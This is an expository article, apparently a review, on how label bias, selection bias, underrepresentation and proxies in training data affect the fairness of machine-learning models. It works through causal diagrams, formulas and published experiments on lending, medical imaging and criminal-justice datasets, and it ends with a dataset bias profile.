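The bias-of-crowds model doesn't help explain the library sample, which could be skewed even if everyone judged each person correctly. It may also be the wrong explanation for a particular set of labels. To find out, the platform could give each annotator several hundred posts whose correct labels it knows. If a few annotators make most of the mistakes on African American English, the individual differences that Connor and Evers emphasise are the better explanation, and the platform should retrain or replace those annotators. If nearly everyone makes the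 mistakes at a similar rate, the platform should change the task.

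## Defining each bias by how it changes the data

Wrong labels and missing records can both produce the same recorded repayment rate for a group. To tell such cases apart, researchers describe each bias as a process that alters complete, correct records in a particular way. They use causal diagrams to show which variables influence which, and formulas to calculate how far each process shifts the recorded probabilities.

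### Causal diagrams

Causal diagrams, such as Pearl's diagram of admissions at Berkeley, join variables with arrows from causes to effects. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), a paper on medical images, gives an example with arrows from age to deafness, from age to bladder cancer, and from smoking to bladder cancer. Deafness and cancer are associated in the population because age contributes to both, but they are not associated among people of the same age. Age and smoking are unrelated in this diagram, but a researcher who studied only cancer patients would find an association between them, because a young patient's cancer is more likely to be due to smoking. Researchers can therefore use a diagram to work out which variables should be associated, and how those associations change when a dataset includes only certain people.

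### A definition of unbiased data

For medical images, the diagram starts with a patient's actual condition, Z, and a protected attribute, A. The condition causes some features of the image, X_Z, and the attribute causes others, X_A. In an example from Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, X_Z is the part of a photograph that shows a skin lesion, and X_A is the colour of the surrounding skin. The label, Y, records the condition, possibly with errors. The data are unbiased if

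P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

A model that already uses the lesion can't predict the label any better by also using skin colour. A badly trained model might still do worse for one group, but the cause would be the training.

"Unbiased" has a technical meaning here. A collection with very few dark-skinned patients can satisfy the definition, because it concerns the relationship between features and labels, not the size of each group. So can a collection whose labels miss a quarter of the cancers in every group. But data are biased under this definition whenever group membership helps to predict the label, even if there is a sound medical reason why it does.

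Jones and colleagues derive three basic ways to violate it:

- In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, A) depends on A. If hospitals in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than hospitals elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced in that area's scans.
- In a prevalence disparity, the condition is more common in one group's records, so P(Z | A) depends on A. A dermatology clinic has records only of people who could get to it. If access differs by race, the share of lesions that are cancerous may differ too, even if the disease is equally common in the whole population.
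- In an annotation disparity, people with the same condition get different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) depends on A. Suppose a language model extracts labels from radiologists' reports and reads English better than Spanish. Patients whose reports are in Spanish will get less accurate labels, and an image classifier may recognise their hospitals by traces that the scanners leave in the pictures.

An invented example shows why each disparity violates the definition. Each group has 100 ill people and 100 healthy people. In each group, a mark appears on the scans of 80 ill people and 20 healthy people, so 80 of the 100 people with the mark are ill. In the table, only one thing changes at a time in group B, and group A stays the same.

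| Change in group B | People with the mark | Of these, labelled ill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 (80 percent) |
| Presentation: the mark appears in only 40 of the 100 ill people | 60 | 40 (67 percent) |
| Prevalence: the group has 40 ill people and 160 healthy ones | 64 | 32 (50 percent) |
| Annotation: a quarter of the ill people get a "healthy" label | 100 | 60 (60 percent) |

In the last three rows, the mark predicts the label less strongly in group B than in group A, so a model that can tell the groups apart will make better predictions. Prevalence matters here only because the mark is an imperfect sign of illness. If every ill person and no healthy person had the mark, everyone with it would be ill in both groups, however common the disease was.

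A real dataset can have several disparities at once, and Jones and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. Their diagrams assume that the condition causes the features, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. In lending, the features often cause the outcome instead, because income helps determine whether someone repays.

### Formulas for wrong labels and missing records

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, analyse label bias and selection bias with formulas that work for loans too. Let p be the true probability that a person with certain features, from a certain group, will repay. Suppose everyone stays in the data, but staff record a share f of the repayers as defaulters and a share g of the defaulters as repayers. Then:

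recorded probability = (1 − f)p + g(1 − p)

This is label bias if f or g differs between groups, and label noise otherwise. When staff make mistakes only about repayers, g is zero and the formula becomes (1 − f)p. Ceccon and colleagues call f the flip factor and vary it in their experiments.

In selection bias, the labels are right but some records are missing. If the bank keeps a share k of the repayers' records and all the defaulters' records, then:

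recorded probability = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

In general, selection multiplies the true odds of repayment (the number of repayers for each defaulter) by the share of repayers' records kept divided by the share of defaulters' records kept. If the bank loses both kinds of record at the same rate, the odds don't change. A group can therefore be underrepresented without any change in its recorded probabilities, although a model will have fewer examples from that group to learn from.

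The same rule gives the 90 percent repayment rate found in group B's records after the prejudiced loan officer's decisions. The officer lent to 36 of the 64 people who would repay and 4 of the 36 who would not. The first share divided by the second is about 5.06, and multiplying the true odds of 64 to 36 by that ratio gives 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

Blum and Stangl (2019) described both processes earlier, in *Recovering from Biased Data*, to study when fairness constraints can undo them. They also combine them, first discarding some of the disadvantaged group's records and then mislabelling some of the rest. If only repayers' records are lost or mislabelled, the recorded probability is (1 − f) × kp / (kp + 1 − p).

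In the paper's example, missing records reverse a decision. Two thirds of the people on one side of a dividing line are truly positive, so a model that predicts the more common label should accept everyone on that side. If the dataset keeps all the negative cases but only a third of the positive ones, the recorded share of positives falls to 40 percent, and the model will reject everyone there. This can happen only where the features leave some uncertainty about the label. If p is 1, the selection formula still gives 1 for any nonzero k.

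The right formula can depend on whether unnoticed cases are missing from the data or mislabeled in it. Favier and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, disproportionately affecting people without Dutch nationality. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report foreigners. Favier and colleagues treat this as possible selection bias, which is the right description if unreported fraudsters are absent from the data. If they are recorded as honest claimants, their labels are wrong and the label formula applies.

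Both formulas make the strong assumptions that the outcome has only two possible values and that mistakes and losses depend only on a person's group and true outcome. They also assume that mistakes and losses leave the person's other features unchanged. If annotators misread slang but not formal sentences in the same dialect, f will vary with the words in a post, so a single number can't describe the errors.

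Other processes need their own models. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method for writing biases as short probabilistic programs. It has a separate model for measurement bias, in which the data contain distorted versions of the features that determine the label. Its example of label bias is a loan application in which staff are biased against one group and also make random mistakes.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a case like that of the school whose tutoring changed its pupils' results. A bank may approve loans fairly but set interest rates with an older model that charges one group more, which makes it harder for that group to repay.

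### Several explanations for one repayment rate

Suppose a bank lends to 1,200 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 600 people have strong files and a 90 percent chance of repaying, and 600 have weak files and a 10 percent chance, so 600 repay in total. Group A's records are complete and correct. The table compares them with three possible versions of group B's records. In the last version, group B actually repays less often, because fewer of its members have strong files.

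| Version | Strong files: repaid | Weak files: repaid | All records: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 540 of 600 (90 percent) | 60 of 600 (10 percent) | 600 of 1,200 (50 percent) |
| Group B, 20 percent of repayers recorded as defaulters | 432 of 600 (72 percent) | 48 of 600 (8 percent) | 480 of 1,200 (40 percent) |
| Group B, a third of repayers' records lost | 360 of 420 (86 percent) | 40 of 580 (7 percent) | 400 of 1,000 (40 percent) |
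| Group B, correct records but fewer strong files | 405 of 450 (90 percent) | 75 of 750 (10 percent) | 480 of 1,200 (40 percent) |

An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would see 40 percent in each version of group B. The formulas explain why the rates differ among people with strong files. With p = 0.9, wrong labels give a rate of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while missing records give 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86.

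The two processes also affect people differently. Wrong labels reduce every repayment probability by a fifth. Missing records hardly affect people who are almost certain to repay, but they affect people with weak credit files slightly more than wrong labels do. The effects are equal at p = 0.5, which both processes reduce to 0.4.

### What the records can rule out

Recording 20 percent of repayers as defaulters caps every recorded repayment probability at 0.8, since p can't exceed 1. In the version with missing records, 86 percent of people with strong files repaid. If the auditor knows that the two groups truly repay equally often and that staff never recorded defaulters as repayers, recording errors alone could explain the overall figures only at a 20 percent error rate. The auditor can rule that out because 86 percent is above the cap. A smaller error rate combined with another bias could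 still fit.

This test needs enough records. If the recorded probability of repayment were 0.8, five people would all be recorded as repayers about a third of the time, but fifty people would all be recorded as repayers only about once in 70,000 tries.

Favier and colleagues generalise the test to mistakes in both directions. One of their invented datasets lists candidates by sex and degree:

| Degree | Men with a favourable label | Women with a favourable label |
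|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75 percent) | 4 of 8 (50 percent) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100 percent) | 6 of 9 (67 percent) |

Suppose these shares are the exact probabilities, and that labels are right more often than wrong. We can then test whether men and women could truly have the same overall rate, with wrong labels causing the whole difference. No male bachelor's graduate has a favourable label and every male doctorate holder has one, so the men's labels cannot be wrong in either direction. Their true rate must therefore be the recorded 71 percent.

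Among women with doctorates, 67 percent have favourable labels, so at most a third of women's favourable labels can have been changed to unfavourable. Women's true favourable rate is therefore between 27 and 41 percent. This explanation requires it to be 71 percent, so the data rule it out.

Now suppose instead that men and women with the same degree should have the same chance of a favourable label. Women's recorded rates are exactly two thirds of men's at every level, so wrong labels for a third of the women who deserved favourable ones would explain the data perfectly. The verdict on label bias therefore depends on what one assumes about a fair world, and people dispute that standard. (Favier and colleagues call the second assumption "We're All Equal", a phrase that Friedler and colleagues use for equality between whole groups.)

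Selection bias is harder to refute. If the auditor assumes that the groups truly have equal overall rates, missing records can explain any recorded difference. The data can contradict selection bias if the auditor instead assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome, because selection bias would then keep the ratio between the two groups' odds constant across features.

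The loan records with missing repayers pass this second test. Among people with strong files, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1 in group A and 6 to 1 in group B. Among people with weak files, they are 1 to 9 and 2 to 27. Group B's odds are two thirds of group A's in both cases. But the same pattern would arise if group B's records were complete and group A's were missing a third of the defaulters, so the records alone can't show which group's data are wrong.

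The auditor also can't tell from the records alone that anything is wrong. If group B's members with strong files really repaid 72 percent of the time and those with weak files 8 percent, perhaps because the bank charged group B more interest, correct records would be identical to the mislabelled ones. The auditor would need outside evidence, such as bank statements that show who paid.

Without such evidence, an auditor can at least calculate a range. If staff mislabelled up to 20 percent of group B's repayers and made no other mistakes, a recorded rate of 40 percent means a true rate between 40 and 50 percent. Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation. The auditor draws a causal diagram and sets a limit on the strength of the bias, and a program searches for the highest and lowest possible values of a fairness measure.

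They found that even small biases can make the range too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, and measures that compare the predictive value of decisions across groups were the most fragile. They also assessed 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods and found at least one of three problems in each: a label that stands in for the real outcome, missing people or outcomes, or a policy like the interest rates. About 60 percent of the datasets had all three.

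The size of a selection bias also depends on which population the data are compared with. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm where women know not to apply. Its records may include every applicant but still omit many women who are qualified for the job. Fawkes and colleagues argue that no rule can settle the choice of population in every case, so the auditor has to state and defend that choice.

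A more modest aim is to identify the general type of bias. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) develops statistics that distinguish between broad families of bias in studies based on health records and insurance claims. It argues that recovering the exact causal diagram may require assumptions that researchers can't defend.

### The "no fair lunch" argument

Jones and colleagues argue that no method for measuring or correcting bias can be right for every dataset. They adapt the name from the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method is best for all problems. The argument has four steps:

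1. A fair model is one that would perform well on data without the unfair influences.
2. Different causal diagrams can fit the same dataset equally well.
3. These diagrams can disagree about which influences are unfair, so a correction that is right under one can be harmful under another.
4. Anyone who chooses a measure or a correction is therefore making causal and ethical assumptions, whether or not they state them.

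They support the second and third steps by pairing each of their unfair examples with a fair one that has the same basic structure. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that predicts outcomes from brain scans should use signs of age. A model for skin lesions should not learn a link between race and cancer that exists only because of unequal access to clinics. Both datasets have a prevalence disparity, and nobody can tell from the records which one needs correcting.

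Likewise, breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs, and a model should take this into account. Late referrals for ultrasound also change how a disease looks, but those delays ought to be eliminated. In the third pair, doctors legitimately consider a patient's age when deciding whether bone loss is osteoporosis, so patients with similar scans can get different diagnoses. When a language model misreads Spanish reports, similar patients also get different labels, but without a medical justification.

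The argument is convincing against any tool meant to remove bias automatically from a table of data, but it does not make all explanations equally plausible. Someone who knows how a language model produced the labels has good reason to suspect the Spanish labels, even if the images alone can't prove it. Jones and colleagues also accept that standard methods might be possible in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear. They doubt that medical imaging is such a field, because hospitals differ so much in equipment, patients and procedures.

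Jones and colleagues suggest separating fair influences from unfair ones by imagining an unbiased setting in which the model might be used and asking whether each influence would still be there. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, accordingly define the fairest model as the one that would classify best without the unfair influences. The test is partly circular, since people have to know what an unbiased setting is before they can imagine one. An influence can be unfair even if it will continue in practice. For example, a hospital might go on underdiagnosing women for years, but its labels would still be unfair. Jones and colleagues call their test simplistic and expect researchers to need a medical ethicist.

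### Judgements behind the diagrams

Critics object that, besides affecting whether an arrow is fair, these judgements determine which variables appear in the diagram and where one ends and another begins. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make this case with studies of discrimination by prosecutors. Researchers often compare defendants with similar criminal records and incomes to isolate the effect of a prosecutor's perception of race. But perceiving someone as Black may already involve beliefs about that person's income or past. If so, holding those beliefs constant removes part of the effect the researchers say they are measuring.

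A researcher may still have a good reason to hold them constant. Perhaps prosecutors should be free to consider a criminal record but not race. That is a view about fair treatment, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often present it as a neutral statistical choice. They think discrimination can be tested, but they want researchers to state and defend their views of what race is and what fair treatment requires.

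Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) also suggest a different kind of diagram that shows the social facts that make up a category such as sex, instead of treating them as its effects. People could then ask how the category's meaning would change if some of those facts were different. Such a diagram might help them argue about whether a practice is discriminatory, but a bank could not use it to find out how many of its labels are wrong.

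The objection is more serious for some diagrams than for others. A lesion is fairly easy to separate from the colour of the skin around it, but it is much harder to decide whether a borrower's postcode and income belong with race or with the ability to repay, because a history of segregation connects them to both.

Jones and colleagues can reply that an engineer who leaves out the diagram, and trains and deploys a model to predict the existing labels, is still making a judgement, because they are treating every influence in the data as acceptable. A diagram at least gives critics something specific to dispute. Some disputes are easier to settle than others. Radiologists could measure the errors in the Spanish labels by rereading a sample of the reports, without agreeing on a theory of social groups, but that wouldn't settle whether doctors should consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis.

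## How much each bias changes a model's decisions

Researchers can measure the effect of a bias by deliberately adding it to a dataset, retraining the model and comparing the new decisions with the old ones. They know exactly what they changed, so they don't have to choose between several explanations for the same records. Ceccon and colleagues tested underrepresentation, label bias and proxies this way. They conclude that the research literature overemphasises underrepresentation, and that wrong labels can do much more harm, especially when proxies are strong.

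### Removing people and changing labels

Ceccon and colleagues experimented on five tables of records and two collections of medical images. The tables covered incomes (Adult), rearrests among defendants scored by COMPAS, violent crime in American communities, employment (Folktables) and German credit. The images were chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. In each dataset, the researchers either deleted random members of a historically disadvantaged group or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They changed only the data used to develop the models, not the test data. They repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

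The table shows the equal opportunity gap. Among people with positive labels, this is the share the model classifies as positive in the advantaged group minus the share in the disadvantaged group. In Adult, a positive label means an income above $50,000. In the medical images, it means a disease or condition, so a positive gap means the model misses a larger share of cases in the disadvantaged group. The models were logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into probabilities) for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

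| Dataset and groups | No added bias | 80 percent of group removed | Whole group removed | 20 percent of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, white and Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Communities, white and other | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
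| Folktables, white and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin photographs, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80 percent of the group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Flipping 20 percent of the group's positive labels widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight comparisons, and flipping all of them did so in six. With all the positive labels flipped, the chest X-ray model detected 3 percent of disease cases in women, down from 44 percent.

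Removing a group completely from the training data sometimes changed the model's decisions about that group. Without any women in its training data, the Adult model identified 41 percent of high-earning women instead of 53 percent. For a random forest, the drop was larger, from 54 to 34 percent. Removing all the unmarried people instead increased the share of unmarried high earners the model identified. This is probably because 45 percent of the married people in the data earned over $50,000, compared with 7 percent of the unmarried, so a model trained only on married people predicted higher incomes for everyone.

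### Why a few wrong labels change many decisions

If staff record a share f of a group's positive cases as negative, a true probability p becomes (1 − f)p in the records. Suppose a model classifies people as positive when their probability is at least 50 percent. If f is 0.2, someone whose true probability is 60 percent has a recorded probability of 48 percent and falls below that threshold. So does everyone else in the group with a true probability between 50 and 62.5 percent.

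When f exceeds 0.5, every recorded probability is below 50 percent, so a model that learned those probabilities perfectly would classify nobody in the group as positive. This helps explain why flipping 80 percent of women's positive labels in Adult produced a gap of 0.52, almost as large as the 0.55 from flipping all of them.

Deleting people at random leaves p unchanged, and the Adult dataset still contains more than a thousand women after 80 percent of them are deleted. That is enough to train a simple model, which can also learn from men how education and occupation relate to income.

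### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

Label bias had much less effect on the gap in the COMPAS and Folktables data, where the other features say little about race. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain why with a formula from probability theory:

p(y | x) = sum over groups a of p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

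Here x is a person's image or other features, y is the label and a is a group. In the formula, the probability of a label given the features is a weighted average of the groups' separate probabilities. Each weight, p(a | x), is the probability that someone with these features belongs to group a. If the features reveal the group, one weight is close to 1 and the model can apply a different rule to each group. Jones and Glocker point out that if the features give no information about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the data and the model applies the same average of the groups' rules to everyone.

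Suppose 60 percent of patients with a faint shadow on an X-ray have a disease, in every group. Doctors recorded a quarter of the diseased patients in group B as healthy, so 45 percent of the group B patients with this shadow are labeled "disease". The table shows the probability a model would learn for patients with the shadow.

| Can the model tell the groups apart? | Group B's share of patients | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
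|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Any | 60 percent | 45 percent |
| Not at all | 20 percent | 57 percent | 57 percent |
| Not at all | 80 percent | 48 percent | 48 percent |

With a threshold of 50 percent, a model that can tell the groups apart misses the disease only in group B. If the model can't tell them apart, the result depends on the size of group B. When group B is small, the correct labels in group A outweigh the errors, and the model finds the disease in both groups. When group B is large, the model misses the disease in both. An auditor who compared the groups would then find no disparity, even though the labels had harmed every patient with the shadow.

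The COMPAS results show the same problem. A positive label here means no rearrest. Flipping all the positive labels of Black defendants moved the equal opportunity gap only from 0.17 to 0.15, because the model got worse for both groups. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the share it classified correctly fell from 85 to 22 percent for white defendants and from 68 to 7 percent for Black defendants. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, classified none of these defendants correctly in either group, so its equal opportunity gap was zero, which is a perfect score.

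### Testing separability

Subgroup separability is how accurately a person's group can be predicted from the model's inputs. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to predict age group, sex, race or skin type from medical images, and measured separability by the classifiers' AUC. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for sex was 0.64 from photographs of the retina but at least 0.98 from chest X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues also use the AUC to measure the strength of proxies. The AUC was below 0.7 for race in COMPAS and Folktables and above 0.9 for both attributes in Adult.

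Jones and colleagues then mislabelled 25 percent of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. For each of eleven combinations of a dataset and an attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. In the five combinations with an AUC under 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. In one chest X-ray dataset, however, mislabelling women also made the model less accurate for men. The researchers suspect the model learned separate rules for the sexes, which left it with fewer useful examples for men.

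These results fit the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below it were skin or retina photographs. Another difference between the image types could explain part of the pattern. Ceccon and colleagues have better evidence because they varied separability within each dataset. They took Adult and Folktables and removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute one at a time. Label bias widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker.

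Biased labels can also make a model better at telling groups apart. After training their disease models, Jones and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to predict the patient's group. Models trained on the biased labels had retained more information about the group where the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original labels showed no such relationship. Parikh and colleagues found something similar with software that outlines faces. As they shrank the outlines in a growing share of women's training images, from none to all, the distance between the average male and female image in the model's internal representation rose from 7.5 to 19.0.

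### When leaving people out looks better than including them

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two biases. They flipped 20 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then compared a model trained with the whole group to one trained without it. In six of the eight comparisons, the equal opportunity gap was smaller for the model trained without the group. They conclude that adding members of a group whose labels are poor can be worse for that group than leaving it out.

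The evidence for this is thin. In five of those six comparisons, the standard deviation was larger than the difference. In the communities data, for example, leaving out the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap by 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The exception was unmarried people in Adult, where leaving them out narrowed the gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. But leaving them out also narrowed the gap by 0.07 when the labels were correct, so about half of the apparent benefit had nothing to do with label errors. The experiments give a good reason to check a group's labels before collecting more data on that group, but they don't support a general policy of leaving disadvantaged groups out.

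### Bias, variance and noise

A model can make more errors for one group even if all the labels are right. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the difference in error rates between groups into three parts, and uses "bias" in a narrow statistical sense.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. Only new features can reduce it.
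- Bias is the additional error of a type of model that can't represent the best rule, such as a weighted sum applied to a curved relationship. The remedy is a more flexible model.
- Variance is the error that comes from the particular records that happened to be in the training set. More records of the same kind reduce it.

If N, B and V are a group's average noise, bias and variance, the difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is:

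|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

To find out how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve, error = αn^(−β) + δ. Here n is the number of records, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the level below which more records can't push it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. Group A has 10,000 records and a δ of 10 percent, so its error is 1 + 10, or 11 percent. Group B's error is 20 percent, which could arise in two ways:

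| Group B's situation | Error now | Error with four times the records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records, δ of 10 percent | 10 + 10 = 20 percent | 5 + 10 = 15 percent |
| 10,000 records, δ of 19 percent | 1 + 19 = 20 percent | 0.5 + 19 = 19.5 percent |

The difference between the groups is now 9 percentage points. Collecting four times as many records from group B would cut it to 4 points in the first case but only to 8.5 in the second. If the difference comes entirely from noise, making the groups' expected errors equal requires either new features or a model that predicts worse than it could for at least one group.

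Chen and colleagues tested a random forest on Adult. When they increased the whole training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners classified as low earners) shrank by 40 percent. Their curves suggest that a gap of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data. The model missed 41 percent of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 16 percent of high-earning men in the same jobs. The researchers suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men, and that more detailed job categories might help. In a dataset of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately when the author was a woman. The results suggested that collecting more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender could eliminate the difference.

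They deliberately left biased labels out of the analysis. If the labels are wrong, more data still reduces variance, but the model's predictions converge on the wrong labels. An engineer who saw the curve flatten might conclude that the model was as good as it could be.

### When a group's share of the data matters

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the curve to allow for what a model learns about one group from another:

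error for group g ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group, and n is the total number of records. If σ is large, only the group's own records help much, but if τ is large, records from any group do. The exponents p and q set how fast each benefit shrinks as records are added. For Adult, the estimated τ was several times σ for both sexes, which fits the small effect of removing women in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment. For a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, τ was close to zero. Rolf and colleagues warn that these estimates vary a lot.

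They also found that the model's overall error rose steeply when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20 percent of a set of skin-lesion photographs. Methods that gave the scarce group more weight in training helped most in such extreme cases, but less than a better mix of data did. More data could also make the model worse. One source had contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training photographs, all of harmless lesions. Without it, the model's AUC on the other photographs rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

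In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict when subgroup shares will matter. They trained a model to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, then retrained it on sets of equal size with different mixtures. A model retrained only on red digits also worked on green ones, because colour is irrelevant to the task. A model retrained without digits under five did badly on them. The model represented red and green digits almost identically, whereas its representations of low and high digits formed separate clusters.

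The researchers prove a limit on the effect for models in which only the last layer is retrained. Among people with the same label, let ε be the largest difference between two groups in the probability that a person's representation falls in any given region. Changing the mixture can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no group's accuracy can change by more than 4 percentage points.

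In real data, when a model represented groups as further apart, its performance on them also tended to depend more on their share of the training data. A chest X-ray model worked equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included them, while a skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from a source it had not been retrained on. For two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, but balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

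These models had already learned from both groups before the retraining. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large. They caution that "white" and "non-white" are coarse categories, and that a model might still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group.

### Whether underrepresentation is overrated

After "Gender Shades" was published, companies collected more data on the groups their face analysis products had misclassified, and the errors fell, according to Rolf and colleagues. This suggests that the original training sets had too few faces from these groups, though the companies may have changed other things too.

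The evidence that skewed data produce biased models is more mixed in face recognition, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that some researchers assume the link. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) tested four face matchers, and two of them did better on African-American faces than on white faces by a standard measure. One of those two separated pictures of the same person from pictures of different people at least as well for African-American as for white faces, although its training data had not been balanced by race. Even with equal separation, false positive rates can differ between the groups when the same threshold is used for both.

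Ceccon and colleagues' finding may also depend on their choice of models. Most of the comparisons trained fairly simple models on tabular data, and such models can learn from few examples. In the chest X-ray data, where a neural network had to learn its own features, removing all the women did widen the gap significantly. The researchers also deleted people at random, which can't reproduce everything that happens when a loan officer refuses most of a group's applicants. Those refusals make the group scarce in the records, but they also change its recorded repayment rate.

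Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original datasets. The COMPAS labels still record rearrests, and software extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. The experiments can therefore show the effect of adding errors to these labels, but not how much harm the existing errors do.

Parikh and colleagues show that biased test labels can distort the measured gap in a model's accuracy between men and women. When they shrank the outlines in half of the women's images, the gap was 11.4 points measured against the altered outlines and 5.5 points against the correct ones. When they shrank the outlines in three quarters of the women's images, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the altered outlines but rose to 17.0 against the correct ones.

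Removing 80 percent of a group is also hard to compare with mislabelling 20 percent of its positive cases, because the experiments don't show how common either is in practice. The results still justify working on the accuracy of labels as well as the number of records from each group, and they give a reason not to assume that a balanced dataset will produce a fair model. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. If good records from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using those records to test models rather than to train them.

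## Detecting and documenting bias, and the legal duty to do so

Unlike researchers who flip labels on purpose, a bank with ordinary loan files doesn't know which labels are wrong, and it rarely has a more reliable set of files for comparison. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose the Data Bias Profile, a short summary that a developer can calculate from the dataset alone. It has one measure each for underrepresentation, label bias and proxies.

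### The Data Bias Profile

The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share. If 70 percent of the records describe group A, the advantaged group, and 30 percent describe group B, the difference is 0.4.

The separation difference is the measure for label bias. A developer trains an ordinary model on part of the dataset and uses it to score the rest. Let AUC(P, N) be the chance that a random person from P gets a higher score than a random person from N, and let A⁺ and A⁻ be the people in group A with positive and negative labels. Then:

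within-group difference = AUC(A⁺, A⁻) − AUC(B⁺, B⁻)

cross-group difference = AUC(A⁺, B⁻) − AUC(B⁺, A⁻)

The separation difference is the average of these two numbers. Suppose a model gives eight borrowers the following scores:

| | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90, 80 | 65, 35 |
| Group B | 60, 30 | 40, 10 |

In group A, both repayers score above both defaulters, so the AUC is 1. In group B, the repayer who scored 30 ranks below the defaulter who scored 40, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. The within-group difference is 0.25. Group A's repayers also outscore both of group B's defaulters, but a repayer from group B outscores a defaulter from group A in only one of four pairs. The cross-group difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the separation difference is 0.5.

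Wrong labels can produce this pattern. If staff recorded some of group B's repayers as defaulters, B⁻ contains people who look just like those in B⁺, and no model can separate the two sets well. A model that can tell the groups apart will also learn to give group B lower scores.

For proxies, the profile uses the AUC of a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the other features, as in the injection experiments.

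Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding each bias to their datasets in turn. Each measure generally rose with the bias it was meant to detect and changed little with the others. The main exception was COMPAS, where flipping labels barely changed the separation difference, probably because the features carry little information about race. The separation difference can therefore miss label bias when the features are weak proxies for the protected attribute.

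The table compares two real profiles. In their discussion, Ceccon and colleagues describe the separation differences only as considerable or low. The last row comes from their models without added bias.

| | Adult, married and unmarried | Folktables, white and other |
|---|---|---|
| Representation difference | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Separation difference | Considerable | Low |
| AUC for predicting the group | 0.99 | 0.68 |
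| Equal opportunity gap | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The model treated groups much less equally in Adult than in Folktables, as one would expect from the other two measures. A developer who looked only at group shares would worry about Folktables instead, because nearly nine in ten of its records describe white people, while unmarried people are only a slight majority in Adult.

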